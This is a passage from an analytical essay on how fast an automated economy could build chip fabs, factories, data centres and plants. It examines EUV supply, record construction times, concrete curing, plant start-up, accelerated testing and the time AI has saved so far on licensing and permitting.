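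Engineers can shorten that wait too. They can send test wafers through only one block of steps, which takes perhaps ten days and allows about 36 rounds a year, but this misses faults caused by steps in different blocks. They can also move a few lots to the front of every queue. Wafers spend much of their three months waiting for a free machine, so the physical minimum is well below three months, and a priority lot can finish in perhaps half the time. But a fab can't give every lot priority, and cutting the queues for all of them would take spare tools, which are expensive and may have backlogs of their own.

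Copying a proven process avoids most of the learning. TSMC had made 4-nanometre chips in Taiwan for more than two years before Arizona 1 began volume production, and the new fab started with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. The fab still had to ramp up, starting at 10,000 wafers a month with a plan to reach 30,000, according to the encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona*. Making more of today's chips would mostly require this kind of ramp-up, which is shorter than the one for a new generation of chips.

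### Whether advanced chips would limit yearly doubling

A reader of Binder's first article suggested that cutting-edge chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that the economy could expand such a small industry ahead of everything else, but conceded that a shortage might not show up in the model. The reader was not persuaded, and thought the limit might appear at about the fourth doubling instead of the first.

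A rough calculation shows why both could be right. Binder estimates that one server can replace a hundred workers, so ten million servers could do the work of a billion. At eight processors per server, that is 80 million processors. Suppose a wafer yields 50 good processors and needs 20 passes through an EUV machine, and each machine manages a million passes a year. Making the processors would then occupy 32 machines, less than a tenth of the world's stock, for a year. If the AI workforce doubled every year after that, the first doubling would also need 32 machines for a year, and the next three would need 64, 128 and 256. The fifth would need 512, more than exist today. This calculation leaves out memory chips, many of which also need EUV, and assumes that other buyers get no advanced chips.

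The answer depends heavily on how much computing a worker's job requires. At a hundred times Binder's central figure, which is still within Carlsmith's estimated range, making the chips for the first billion workers would take 3,200 EUV machine-years, or almost nine years of work by the entire stock of machines. The supply of EUV machines would then limit the explosion from the start.

Another reader pointed out that older generations of chips, which don't need EUV, would be much easier to scale up. ASML expects to ship about 130 of its best machines for older methods in 2026, twice the number of EUV machines, and Chinese manufacturers have used such machines to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. These chips cost more to make and use more electricity for the same work. In Binder's model, output could still double in about a year and a half if computing and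 robots cost ten times as much as expected. An economy that had to use older chips would grow more slowly, but could still grow very fast by today's standards.

Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed. If the world's stock of advanced computing grew by 40% a year, and algorithms needed 30% less computing each year for the same work, the AI workforce could double annually. Better algorithms can run on chips already in use, so that part of the growth doesn't have to wait for a fab.

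## The fastest industrial builds on record

Record builds show what human crews can do with known methods when the owner is in a hurry. People who expect an industrial explosion often cite them. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, for example, takes Tesla's Shanghai factory, "built in 168 days", as current best practice and infers that robots could put up large factories in three to six months. But the best-known figures often cover only part of a project.

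| Project | Usual figure | Longer count | What the longer count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai car factory, 2019 | 168 days | 17 months | Agreement with the city to first cars |
| Colossus 1 data centre, 2024 | 122 days | 131 days | First visible site work to 100,000 processors |
| Colossus 2 data centre, 2025 | 91 days | 233 days | Land clearing to first group of processors |
| Hornsdale battery, Australia, 2017 | 63 days | 147 days | Choice of supplier to operation |
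| Hanford B reactor, 1944 | Under 12 months | 20 months | Choice of site to first chain reaction |

### Tesla's factory in Shanghai

The electricity came on at Tesla's Shanghai factory 168 working days after Tesla applied for a power supply, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (Monika, 2019). With a five-day week, that is almost eight months. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) described the 168 days as the time "from permits to a finished plant", and people usually quote the figure that way, but it is not the time Tesla took to build the factory.

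Tesla built the factory in ten months, according to its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019). To build it in three to six months, robots would have to work 1.7 to 3.3 times as fast as Tesla's crews. Tesla broke ground on 7 January 2019, made trial cars in October and made its first deliveries from the plant, 15 cars for its own employees, on 30 December. The plant had made just under 1,000 cars by then, Tesla (2020) reported.

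Some of the work came before the groundbreaking. Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019) dates the agreement with the city to July 2018 and the land-use approval to October. The site was in an established industrial park, state-owned banks lent quickly, and Tesla had been making the same car in California for two years. The factory also opened well below its planned size, with an eighth of the power supply it would eventually need.

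The speed doesn't seem to have made the factory expensive. Tesla said the factory cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than its American production lines for the same car, though lower prices in China and lessons learned in California must explain some of that. The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed* put the estimated cost of the whole project at $7.3 billion. In 2023 the plant supplied more than half of the 1.8 million cars Tesla delivered worldwide.

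Tesla later built a battery factory nearby, which made its first product nine months after the company acquired the land, three months faster than the car factory. That count also leaves out earlier work on approvals. Lin-gang Special Area's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) says Tesla had been using a streamlined approvals service since December 2023, about 14 months before production began. The battery factory was a much smaller project, at about $200 million.

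A helpful city government doesn't guarantee this pace. Toyota's Lexus broke ground on an electric car factory in Shanghai in June 2025 and expects to start production in August 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai substation powers up Lexus' EV production plans* (2026). That is 26 months, compared with less than 12 for Tesla, though both companies fully owned their plants and had official support. Lexus planned to finish construction in August 2026, a year before the expected start of production.

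### Two data centres in Memphis

Elon Musk's xAI says it brought the first part of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* roughly supports this. It dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024 and estimates that 100,000 processors were running by 2 September, 131 days later. It puts the cost up to that point at $5.3 billion.

xAI's 122-day build time is misleading because the company moved into a former Electrolux factory and didn't have to put up the main building. SpaceX acknowledges this in its *S-1/A* (2026), a filing for its share offering, but still compares the 122 days with about two years for a smaller data centre on empty land. The processors had probably been on order for some time too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about six months as the usual lead time even for purchases of under $1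 billion. According to NVIDIA, which made the processors, training started 19 days after the first rack arrived.

To supplement the mobile turbines, xAI built two substations itself, at $24 million each. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that this took 97 days, while the local utility would have needed 12 to 18 months. Long after the site opened, xAI replaced the original chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site lost about a quarter of its computing capacity for several weeks in autumn 2025 during the change. Anthropic has used the whole data centre since mid-2026.

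SpaceX says the first group of processors at the second site, Colossus 2, came online even faster, in 91 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* finds that crews were clearing land on 28 February 2025 and that the processors were running by about 19 October. A 91-day count ending then would have started on about 20 July, when crews had been on site for almost five months.

The permanent power supply was not ready either. xAI bought a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where it could run temporary turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. SpaceXSI agrees in its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026) to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. It received its permit for a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026, after more than seven months of review. The first processors had started about five months earlier.

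Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that a draft put the cost of Colossus 2's first two groups of processors at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. This figure can't include the processors themselves. Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost, $35.8 billion for 946 MW by June 2026, works out at about $38 million per megawatt.

According to xAI's figures, its second data centre, Colossus 2, was built faster than its first. Epoch AI's dates suggest that the first stage of each went at the same pace, adding about one megawatt of computing a day. But over the next eight months Colossus 2 added about three megawatts a day. Experience, and perhaps the larger site, seems to have increased how much xAI could build at once more than it shortened the wait for the first output.

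### A battery and a wartime reactor

In March 2017 Musk promised to deliver a large battery to South Australia within 100 days of signing a contract, or provide it for free. The state chose Tesla on 7 July, but the 100 days didn't start until 29 September, when the parties signed the grid connection agreement. Tesla had installed about half of the battery packs by then. The 100 MW battery began operating on 1 December.

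The Hornsdale battery in South Australia stands next to a wind farm that already had a grid connection, and Tesla had built a smaller battery in California in about three months the year before. The project cost about A$90 million, and its owner, Neoen, expanded it by 50% in 2020. Even the longer count of 147 days is extremely short for a power project, so this record holds up better than most.

The Hanford B reactor is more surprising because the technology was almost completely new. The chemical company DuPont built it in Washington State to make plutonium for bombs. Crews started work on the reactor building in October 1943, and the reactor went critical on 26 September 1944, 22 months after the first controlled chain reaction.

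The reactor lost power within a day or so of starting up. The chain reaction was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons, and the physicists had not expected the effect to be so strong. DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 2,000 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design. Loading fuel into the extra channels solved the problem, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. Without them, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor.

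Hanford's plants, including two more reactors, cost about $390 million at the time. The B reactor generated no electricity, had no modern containment building and returned its cooling water to the Columbia River with some radioactivity in it. The American government now expects cleaning up Hanford to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, though most of the waste comes from later decades of production. A power company today could not build as quickly without making some of the same choices.

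### What made them fast

The cases differ a great deal, but their builders used many of the same methods. Some of these methods could work for every project at once, while others work only for a project that gets ahead of others.

| Method | Example | Could every project use it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Settling approval early, or starting on temporary permission | Quick approvals in Shanghai, temporary turbines in Mississippi | Yes, if governments allow it |
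| Designing while building | DuPont started the B reactor weeks before its pilot reactor first ran | Yes, with more rework |
| Working day and night | Crews at Colossus 1 | Only with enough workers or robots |
| Getting priority from suppliers | Rented turbines at Colossus 2 | No |
| Keeping the same team and design | Tesla's second battery project | Slowly with people, perhaps quickly with robots |
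| Accepting waste | Spare fuel channels at Hanford, replaced chillers at Colossus 1 | Partly, because spare equipment is scarce in a boom |

Early approval did much the same for the first Wilhelmshaven gas terminal. Round-the-clock work can matter as much. A single eight-hour shift, five days a week, covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, so running shifts around the clock gives a site about four times as many working hours. The gain is smaller if crews have to wait for deliveries or for concrete to harden.

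Owners accept the extra cost and waste because opening sooner is worth so much to them. According to Cleanview, Anthropic's contract for computing is worth $1.25 billion a month. At that price, opening a month earlier would pay for about fifty of xAI's substations. Most factory owners earn far less from opening a month early, so they have good reason to build at an ordinary pace. Ordinary construction times are therefore weak evidence of how fast construction can go. In an industrial explosion, many more owners would find it worth paying for speed.

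### From one record to a whole economy

A record shows that a build time is possible, but other projects in the same year may not have been able to match it, because the record holder is the fastest of many and usually had unusually good conditions. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites estimates that Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 MW, while large projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, though those companies were also in a hurry and had plenty of money. For the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years.

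Record build times may not generalise, mainly because the record-setters got priority from suppliers. xAI's Colossus 2 and its sister site took about 1,140 MW of rented turbines from one supplier, Solaris. That was 67% of Solaris's order book, and it left about 560 MW for all other customers. If three developers had each wanted as much as xAI, at least one would have had to wait or look elsewhere. Offering more money would have changed who waited, but not how many turbines were produced that year.

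Average waits lengthened while xAI was setting records. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* reports that the time to get grid power to an American data centre rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. It attributes this to the growing size of the projects, so xAI's priority does not explain the whole increase. Anyone who looked only at the records would think that data centres had become faster to build.

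The data-centre boom is also some evidence on the other side, because a whole industry has grown quickly, not just one company. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Investment in AI computing infrastructure has doubled as a share of American GDP, to 1.4%. But an industry of that size, like solar before it, can still draw workers and equipment from the rest of the economy, which an industrial explosion eventually could not.

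Those who expect an explosion can answer that human crews set all of these records, so robots could beat them. Experienced workers, such as electricians who have wired a large data centre, are among the scarcest inputs. Robots could copy skills from one another, so each site could have an experienced team working day and night. They could also staff extra shifts at turbine and transformer factories, which would ease the competition for priority.

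This is a good reply for the parts of a project that are mostly labour, but a weaker one for equipment whose makers must first build new factories, at least in the early years. Robots would make it easier for a thousand sites to match Tesla's ten months, but only if each site's production machinery were ready when its building was.

Some of the projects that matter most have also never been built in a few months, even when money was plentiful and the government was eager. Of the fast cases described earlier, the very large Taiwanese fab took about 20 months, the shallow Cadia Hill mine took almost six years and the Zhangzhou 1 reactor took five. Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor was faster, reaching the grid in the 1990s a little over three years after its first concrete was poured.

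## Waiting times set by chemistry, commissioning and testing

Even with robot crews and machinery that arrives on time, builders still have to let concrete harden, get new processes running steadily and show that equipment will last. Some of these waits are set by chemistry, while others depend on the engineer's choice of method or on rules about how much proof is needed before work continues. People who think physical processes set the pace often call these waits irreducible, but that isn't true of all of them.

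### When concrete is strong enough

Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water, a process called hydration. The products of the reaction grow into a solid mass that binds the sand and gravel together. Hydration is fastest in the first few days but can go on for years.

Concrete strength is usually specified at 28 days. The National Precast Concrete Association describes this as an arbitrary age that specification writers chose so that everyone would test samples at the same point. Concrete typically has about 75% of its 28-day strength after a week, and some mixes reach 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi), a common requirement, within 24 hours. Concrete also keeps gaining strength after 28 days, and the Concrete Centre (2021) calculates that a further gain of about 18% is implicit in the European design code. ACI's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that 28 days is only the default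 in the American code and that a designer can specify another age.

Builders mostly need to know when concrete can carry the next load, which is well before it reaches full strength. *Revisiting (Early Opening) Strengths for Pavement* (Zeller, Masten and Hanson, 2026) describes a Minnesota experiment in which a snowplough drove over road slabs three to ten and a half hours old. Researchers left the ruts unrepaired. An 80,000-pound truck then crossed the slabs 80 times a day, and the researchers saw no further damage for about six years. In 2023 Minnesota lowered the concrete strength it requires before opening a new road from 3,000 psi to 2,000, so crews now wait about one day instead of two or three. On one motorway near St Paul, a schedule based on the lower requirement recovered 15 working days. A floor that has to hold itself up needs a larger margin than a road slab, which rests on the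 ground.

Temperature matters as much as age. NRMCA (2021), the American ready-mixed concrete association, explains that engineers can estimate the strength of concrete in place from its temperature history. The simplest formula adds up degree-hours:

*M* = Σ(*T* − *T*₀)Δ*t*

Here *T* is the concrete's temperature and *T*₀ is the temperature at which hydration practically stops, often taken as −10°C. In an example from Iowa, a mix needed 1,058 degree-hours before the road could open. At an average of 23°C, it would gain 33 degree-hours per hour and be ready in 32 hours. At 5°C it would need 71 hours, and at 50°C about 18 hours. The formula becomes less accurate at high temperatures, and too much heat lowers the concrete's final strength.

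Factories that make precast parts can control the temperature and choose a fast mix, so their concrete can reach its specified strength in a day. Some other cements gain strength even faster. For night repairs on a busy motorway, California's highway agency required a fast-setting concrete to reach a bending strength of about 400 psi within four hours. Fast mixes cost more, and some crack early or wear out sooner, so Zeller and colleagues recommend lowering excessive strength requirements and using ordinary mixes where possible.

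The Samsung engineer's list of developments that would change the forecast included concrete that reaches full strength in hours. Builders seldom need that, because work can usually continue before the concrete reaches full strength. If a building requires 20 pours in sequence, and each has to harden for three days before work continues, cutting the wait to one day would save 40 days, even if every pour still took a month to reach full strength.

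### Concrete mixes chosen with AI

AI can help find mixes that harden sooner. Meta, the cement maker Amrize and the University of Illinois developed a model to do this. Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (*BOxCrete*, 2026) trained it on 533 strength measurements from 123 mixes, taken at ages from one to 28 days. The model predicts how a mix will gain strength and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. It then proposes mixes that seem likely to improve on earlier ones, and its proposals get better with each new test result.

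The aim was to cut carbon emissions as well as time. Slag from steelmaking and ash from coal plants can replace some of the cement, but they react more slowly, so low-carbon concrete usually gains strength late. Meta (2025) announced in July that builders had used one of the new mixes in a floor slab at its data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota. According to ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center*, the mix replaced 40% of the cement, still reached 4,000 psi 43% faster than the original, and took about a week off the schedule for placing concrete.

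Meta (2026) describes the gain as reaching full structural strength 43% faster, but Amrize's *What Is AI-Optimized Concrete?* claims only faster early strength, which fits ENR's figure better.

The search took 18 physical trials, about a tenth as many as a conventional search would have needed. But it also drew on the university's earlier tests of more than a hundred mixes, and it did not shorten the 28-day tests. Meta acknowledges that AI does not change laboratory validation, field trials, engineering sign-off or code compliance. The model's typical error is about 690 psi, a third of the strength that Minnesota requires before opening a road, so crews would still need to measure the concrete's actual strength.

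### Starting up a process plant

Concrete curing delays a project by days or weeks, but a plant that refines metal or makes chemicals can take years to reach full output. In 1998 the metallurgist Terry McNulty compared 41 such plants and drew four typical ramp-up curves. Hatch's *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025) lists what the plants on each curve had in common. Plants on the best curve used mature technology, detailed pilot tests and well-trained staff. Plants on lower curves had problems such as prototype equipment, poorly understood raw materials or rushed engineering. Plants on the worst curve had prototype equipment in at least two critical steps, and their engineers did not understand the chemistry.

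*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study by the research organisation RAND, measured the effect of new technology using confidential company data on 44 North American plants. Companies had planned about three and a half months for start-up on average, but it took seven. The table gives average output in the second six months after start-up for the 43 plants with production data. A "new step" is a stage of the process that includes technology nobody had used commercially before.

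| Plants | Number | Output as a share of design capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No new steps | 9 | 94% |
| One or more new steps | 34 | 66% |
| Mainly liquids or gases | 28 | 84% |
| Mainly solids | 15 | 49% |
| All | 43 | 72% |

Merrow and colleagues found that four factors accounted for about 90% of the variation in output. With rounded coefficients, their equation is

output (%) = 86 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 18*S*

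where *N* is the number of new steps and *W* is the difficulty of handling waste, on a scale from 0 to 5. *S* is 1 for a plant that handles mainly solids and 0 otherwise. *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and material calculations that engineers based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. They use these calculations to decide how large each machine should be.

For a solids plant with average waste problems (*W* = 2), the equation predicts 93% of design capacity if the plant copies an earlier one, so that it has no new steps and all its calculations rest on real data. If the plant has three new steps and real data for only 30% of its calculations, the prediction falls to about 40%. This difference is especially important for an industrial explosion because mines, smelters and cement works all handle solids.

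These plants are now around half a century old, and modern sensors and controls should help, but steel mills also started up slowly in later decades. Lager (2012) reproduces a comparison in which no mill reached design capacity within a year and only one did within two years. The mills with more new technology took longer. New mines take about two and a half years on average to reach steady design capacity, far longer than Cadia Hill's five weeks.

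Slow chemistry explains little of this, since many industrial reactions take minutes or hours. Finding faults, redesigning equipment and waiting for replacement parts take up most of the time. Merrow and colleagues note that a plant that still works badly after a year usually needs a lot of new investment. AI could find the causes of poor performance sooner. According to MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty in *McNulty Curves*, start-up often takes about three times as many operating and maintenance staff as normal running, and owners frequently realise this too late. Robots could supply some of the extra labour. MacKinnon and colleagues also argue that a well-prepared owner, with money and a team ready to fix problems, can do better than McNulty's best curve.

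Rushing construction can move the delay to start-up. Suppose a carefully engineered plant opens after 24 months and runs at 90% of capacity, while a rushed one opens after 18 months but runs at 50%. By month 36, the careful plant will have produced the equivalent of 10.8 months of full output and the rushed plant only nine.

### Why a small pilot plant can mislead

Engineers build pilot plants to find such problems early, but a process can behave differently at a larger scale. A tank ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid, but its walls have only 100 times the area. If the reaction gives off heat and the walls carry it away, each litre gets a tenth as much cooling, so the large tank may overheat with the same chemicals and starting temperature. Stirring also becomes less even, and powders that flowed through the pilot's pipes may clump in a large hopper.

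Some problems also take longer to appear than a pilot test lasts. If a plant recycles its process liquid and replaces 1% of it each day, an impurity from the ore will build up until the discarded liquid removes as much of it as the ore brings in. The impurity would reach only 13% of its final concentration in a two-week test, and would take about 300 days to reach 95%.

Engineers can avoid most of that wait by adding the impurity at its final concentration on the first day. They have to know which impurities will build up, so a better understanding of the chemistry could save almost a year. The *New Technology White Paper* from the consultancy Independent Project Analysis (IPA) warns that developers often make the opposite mistake, feeding pilot plants with clean laboratory materials instead of the less pure ones that the commercial plant will use. It also finds that some discover the need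 for a pilot far too late, when they are already developing the first commercial plant.

### Testing whether equipment will last

A plant can run well for a year and then wear out. Engineers can't wait ten years to learn whether a component lasts ten years, so they make it age faster, usually with heat. The Arrhenius relation describes how many chemical reactions speed up as the temperature rises. If one such reaction causes the failure, a test speeds up ageing by a factor of

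exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)].

*E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin. Chipmakers commonly test new chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C. The table applies the formula to this test for a chip that will run at 55°C.

| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Speed-up | Years of use that 1,000 hours represents | Test time for ten years of use |
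|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 2.6 | 163 days |
| 0.7 | 78 | 8.9 | 47 days |
| 1.0 | 500 | 57 | 7 days |

Engineers often assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV. If the true value is 0.5 eV, a test that they think simulates almost nine years of use simulates less than three. They can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures, but the cooler tests take longer.

The relation does not apply when something other than heat causes the damage. A robot's gears wear out because they turn, and metal fatigue depends mainly on how often and how far a part bends. Engineers can speed up both kinds of damage by running the part continuously, but only if it gets no hotter than it would in normal use. Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in service, such as a plastic seal softening. Different kinds of damage may also interact, for example when vibration cracks a coating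 and moisture then corrodes the metal underneath.

An economy that grew very fast would need less of this evidence. Binder expects it to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and a machine that has to last only a year needs much less proof of durability than one that has to last twenty. A test with a speed-up of 78 would cover a year of use in less than five days. Building for a short life would not work for dams, or for anything else that stays dangerous after its owner stops needing it.

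### Nuclear fuel

New nuclear fuels are the slowest case and have typically taken twenty years or more to develop and prove safe. In a power reactor, fuel pellets swell, crack and release gas, while their metal tubes corrode. Developers irradiate samples in a test reactor, let them cool for months and cut them open behind thick shielding. They then usually put a few trial rods in a commercial reactor, where fuel stays for four to six years.

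The American programme for TRISO, a fuel of tiny uranium particles with carbon and ceramic coatings, began in 2002. Its first irradiation test kept fuel in the reactor for three years, from late 2006 to late 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the results of the first two tests in 2020, 18 years after the programme began. Much of the remaining time went on learning to make good particles, preparing and examining samples, and review.

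Even the years in the reactor depend partly on the method. Fuel that releases 40 kilowatts per kilogram takes 1,500 days to release 60 megawatt-days per kilogram, a total close to the usual American limit. At three times the power per kilogram, it would take 500 days, but a normal rod would get much too hot. The temperature difference between a rod's centre and its surface is *qr*²/4*k*, where *q* is the heat released per unit of volume, *r* is the radius and *k* is now the fuel's thermal conductivity. A rod 42% thinner can therefore release three times the power per kilogram with the same temperature difference.

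Idaho National Laboratory's FAST experiments use thin rods for this reason. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's MiniFuel experiments use samples so small that they heat almost evenly. Researchers combine the results with computer models of a full-sized rod. These tests can still miss corrosion and slow deformation, which depend on time as well as how much energy the fuel has released.

Developers can also save time by changing less about the fuel. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American companies worked on fuels that would better withstand a loss of cooling. They had test rods in a power reactor in Georgia by 2018, partly because some designs only added a coating to existing fuel tubes. Several newer reactor companies have chosen TRISO, so they can use evidence the government programme has already gathered. The zero-power tests of 2026 released so little energy that they added almost nothing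 to the evidence on how long fuel lasts.

### Copying, simulation and parallel tests

Copying a proven design is the quickest way through testing. The projects in RAND's sample spent an average of 25 months in research and development, but standard plants skipped that stage and already had data for sizing their equipment. An automated economy that mostly copied proven plants would avoid much of this work, as TSMC's first Arizona fab did, but it would still have to check whether local ore, water or weather differed enough to matter.

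Simulation can replace some tests of a new design. Engineers already trust it for the stress in a steel frame or the heat flow through a wall, but much less for sticky powders or corrosion. RAND's equation gives a rough estimate of the possible gain from better models. Solids plants had real data for only 26% of their heat and material calculations. If simulations made the other 74% as reliable, and if unreliable calculations were what had lowered output, average output would rise from 49% to about 73% of design capacity.

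Tests that can't be simulated can often run at the same time, though this means more failed trials. A laboratory could test all 123 concrete mixes at once and have every result in 28 days. Baten and colleagues instead worked in six phases, which would take at least 24 weeks if each phase waited for 28-day results.

### Who bears the risk of less testing

Developers can also save time by accepting more failures, much as a government can by skipping a full permit review. Suppose a 12-month test would catch a fault that has a 20% chance of existing and would take 24 months to fix after opening. Skipping the test saves 12 months and adds an average of 4.8 months of repairs.

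Whether that is reasonable depends on who bears the harm if there is a fault. Minnesota sometimes lets contractors allow residents' cars onto new concrete early, at the contractor's own risk. When vehicles left ruts in a new county road there in 2016, the state first recommended replacing the concrete. The county agreed instead to check samples for cracks and accept a two-year warranty. In both cases, much of the cost of a mistake would fall on the contractor. But a chemical plant explosion or reactor leak also harms neighbours who had no say in the schedule, and although insurance and liability rules can make the owner pay for damage, they can't reverse deaths.

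Rapid growth makes hidden faults more dangerous. If the number of machines doubles every year and a fault appears after three years of use, only an eighth of the machines will be old enough to show it. The rest will have the same fault, and factories will still be making more. Running a few machines much harder than the others could reveal some faults earlier. Building several designs would limit the damage from the faults that remain, although engineers would have less experience with each one.

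## What AI has shortened in engineering so far

AI tools have cut some engineering tasks from weeks to a day, but there is much less evidence that they have made any plant or mine open sooner. A faster task shortens a project only if the task is on the critical path. Builders have rarely reported that AI changed a site's schedule. One exception is Meta's Minnesota data centre, where AI-selected concrete saved about a week of concrete work, though the data centre may not have opened a week earlier.

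### Licensing and environmental documents

American reactor developers must describe their plants and safety cases in documents thousands of pages long. The Department of Energy (2026) tested Everstar software that converts a safety analysis written for the department into the form the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for a commercial licence. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory used a Microsoft tool to draft a chapter of such an analysis. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* reports results for tools that help officials with environmental reviews.

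| Task | Time saved | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a safety analysis into one licence chapter | One day instead of four to six weeks | One trial, compared with a team's usual time |
| Drafting one chapter of a safety analysis | About 50% | Estimate by safety analysts who read the draft |
| Sorting and summarising public comments | 94% | Average over more than ten government cases |
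| Finding information in earlier reviews | About 50% | Feedback from test users |
| Drafting sections of an environmental impact statement | Up to about 15% | Judgement of 19 experts on sample tasks |

Both reactor trials used a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor, so no real project got its licence sooner. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the converted chapter was 208 pages long and that an expert judged it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue.

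The Idaho chapter was rougher, partly because the researchers used GPT-4o, as the laboratory's secure government cloud offered only older models. The draft described boric acid controls and emergency cooling systems that the reactor did not have, and gave its power as 600 MW, although the test facility can host reactors of at most 20 MW. It also included some of the AI agents' conversation with one another. The analysts still expected the draft to halve the work, and a current model would presumably do better.

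How much time AI would save on an application depends on how many teams the developer has working on it at once. Suppose the application has 12 chapters and each takes a team five weeks. A small company with one team would need 60 weeks, so AI that drafted a chapter a day would save it more than a year. A large company with 12 teams could finish in five weeks without AI, so it would save only about a month. Either company would still need experts to check the drafts and engineers to finish the calculations behind them.

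AI saves little time in writing environmental statements. OpenAI (2026), which sells the AI agent used in the drafting test, estimates the saving at one to five hours per subsection. If five people split the writing of a 100-subsection statement equally, each would save 20 to 100 hours, or at most two and a half working weeks of a process that has taken 4.5 years on average.

The drafting test does not support OpenAI's forecast that approval times for federally reviewed projects will fall from months to weeks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) explains that the test's 102 tasks came from published statements. Other people had therefore already done the field surveys and settled the disputes.

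### Review times at the nuclear regulator

The NRC's licensing reviews have become faster, and Basia Sall, the commission's chief data officer, gives AI some of the credit (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

Changes in procedure, rather than AI, probably explain most of the reduction in reactor review times so far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months on such reviews to administrative improvements, such as carrying out several reviews in parallel. An executive order of May 2025 set an 18-month limit on reviews of new reactors, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the order "the catalyst"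 in the agency's *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order* (2026). In January 2026 the NRC still listed its trials of general-purpose chatbots as "pre-deployment", so they can't have contributed much to the reviews of 2025.

NRC staff also have an AI assistant, which Nakanishi describes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. It helps them review requests to raise the output of existing reactors by summarising applications, checking them for missing parts and comparing them with earlier ones. Nakanishi calls it useful for routine, administrative tasks but gives no figure for time saved. Faster reviews could provide extra electricity relatively soon because the reactors already exist, though some owners would first have to replace pumps or turbines.

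Other fast reviews have not yet led to earlier power generation. The NRC renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, a record according to Power Magazine, but the plant was already running. TerraPower got its permit for Kemmerer nine months early, but it still has to finish the reactor and get an operating licence, and a late delivery of fuel or a large component could cancel the gain.

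AI might save more time if regulators and applicants both used it. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) model a reactor design review that takes 42 months today. They project 21 months if each side uses AI internally, and 15 if their AI agents can also exchange information directly.

The additional saving comes from the NRC's formal questions to applicants, which numbered more than 4,000 for NuScale's small reactor design. Several managers handle each question before the applicant sees it, and one round typically takes 60 to 90 days. Under the proposal, agents would settle simple factual questions themselves and keep a record, while people would approve any formal request. In a mock review, two agents handled a question and a follow-up in under two minutes.

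The projection rests on the researchers' own estimates of how much work AI could take over. Dave and colleagues argue that many questions are simple, noting that 95% of 1,236 documents in NRC files had no blocking issue, such as missing data from a supplier. But a question can require months of new engineering even when nothing outside the company delays it. NuScale also redesigned some emergency cooling valves during its review, so the NRC had to examine them again. The executive order's 18-month limit is already shorter than the 21 months projected for AI without direct exchange between agents.

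The largest claimed saving comes from Microsoft, which sells the software involved. According to its *Aalo Atomics sees 92% cut in permit time with Azure* (2026), the reactor company Aalo "anticipates" that the software will cut permitting from four years to four months, but elsewhere Microsoft presents the 92% cut as already achieved. Aalo's test reactor provides no evidence for the figure, because it did not go through the NRC's full licensing process.

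### Mineral exploration

KoBold Metals, an American company, uses AI to decide where to drill. Its most advanced project is the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, which it did not discover. Earlier owners had already drilled it when KoBold bought a stake in late 2022.

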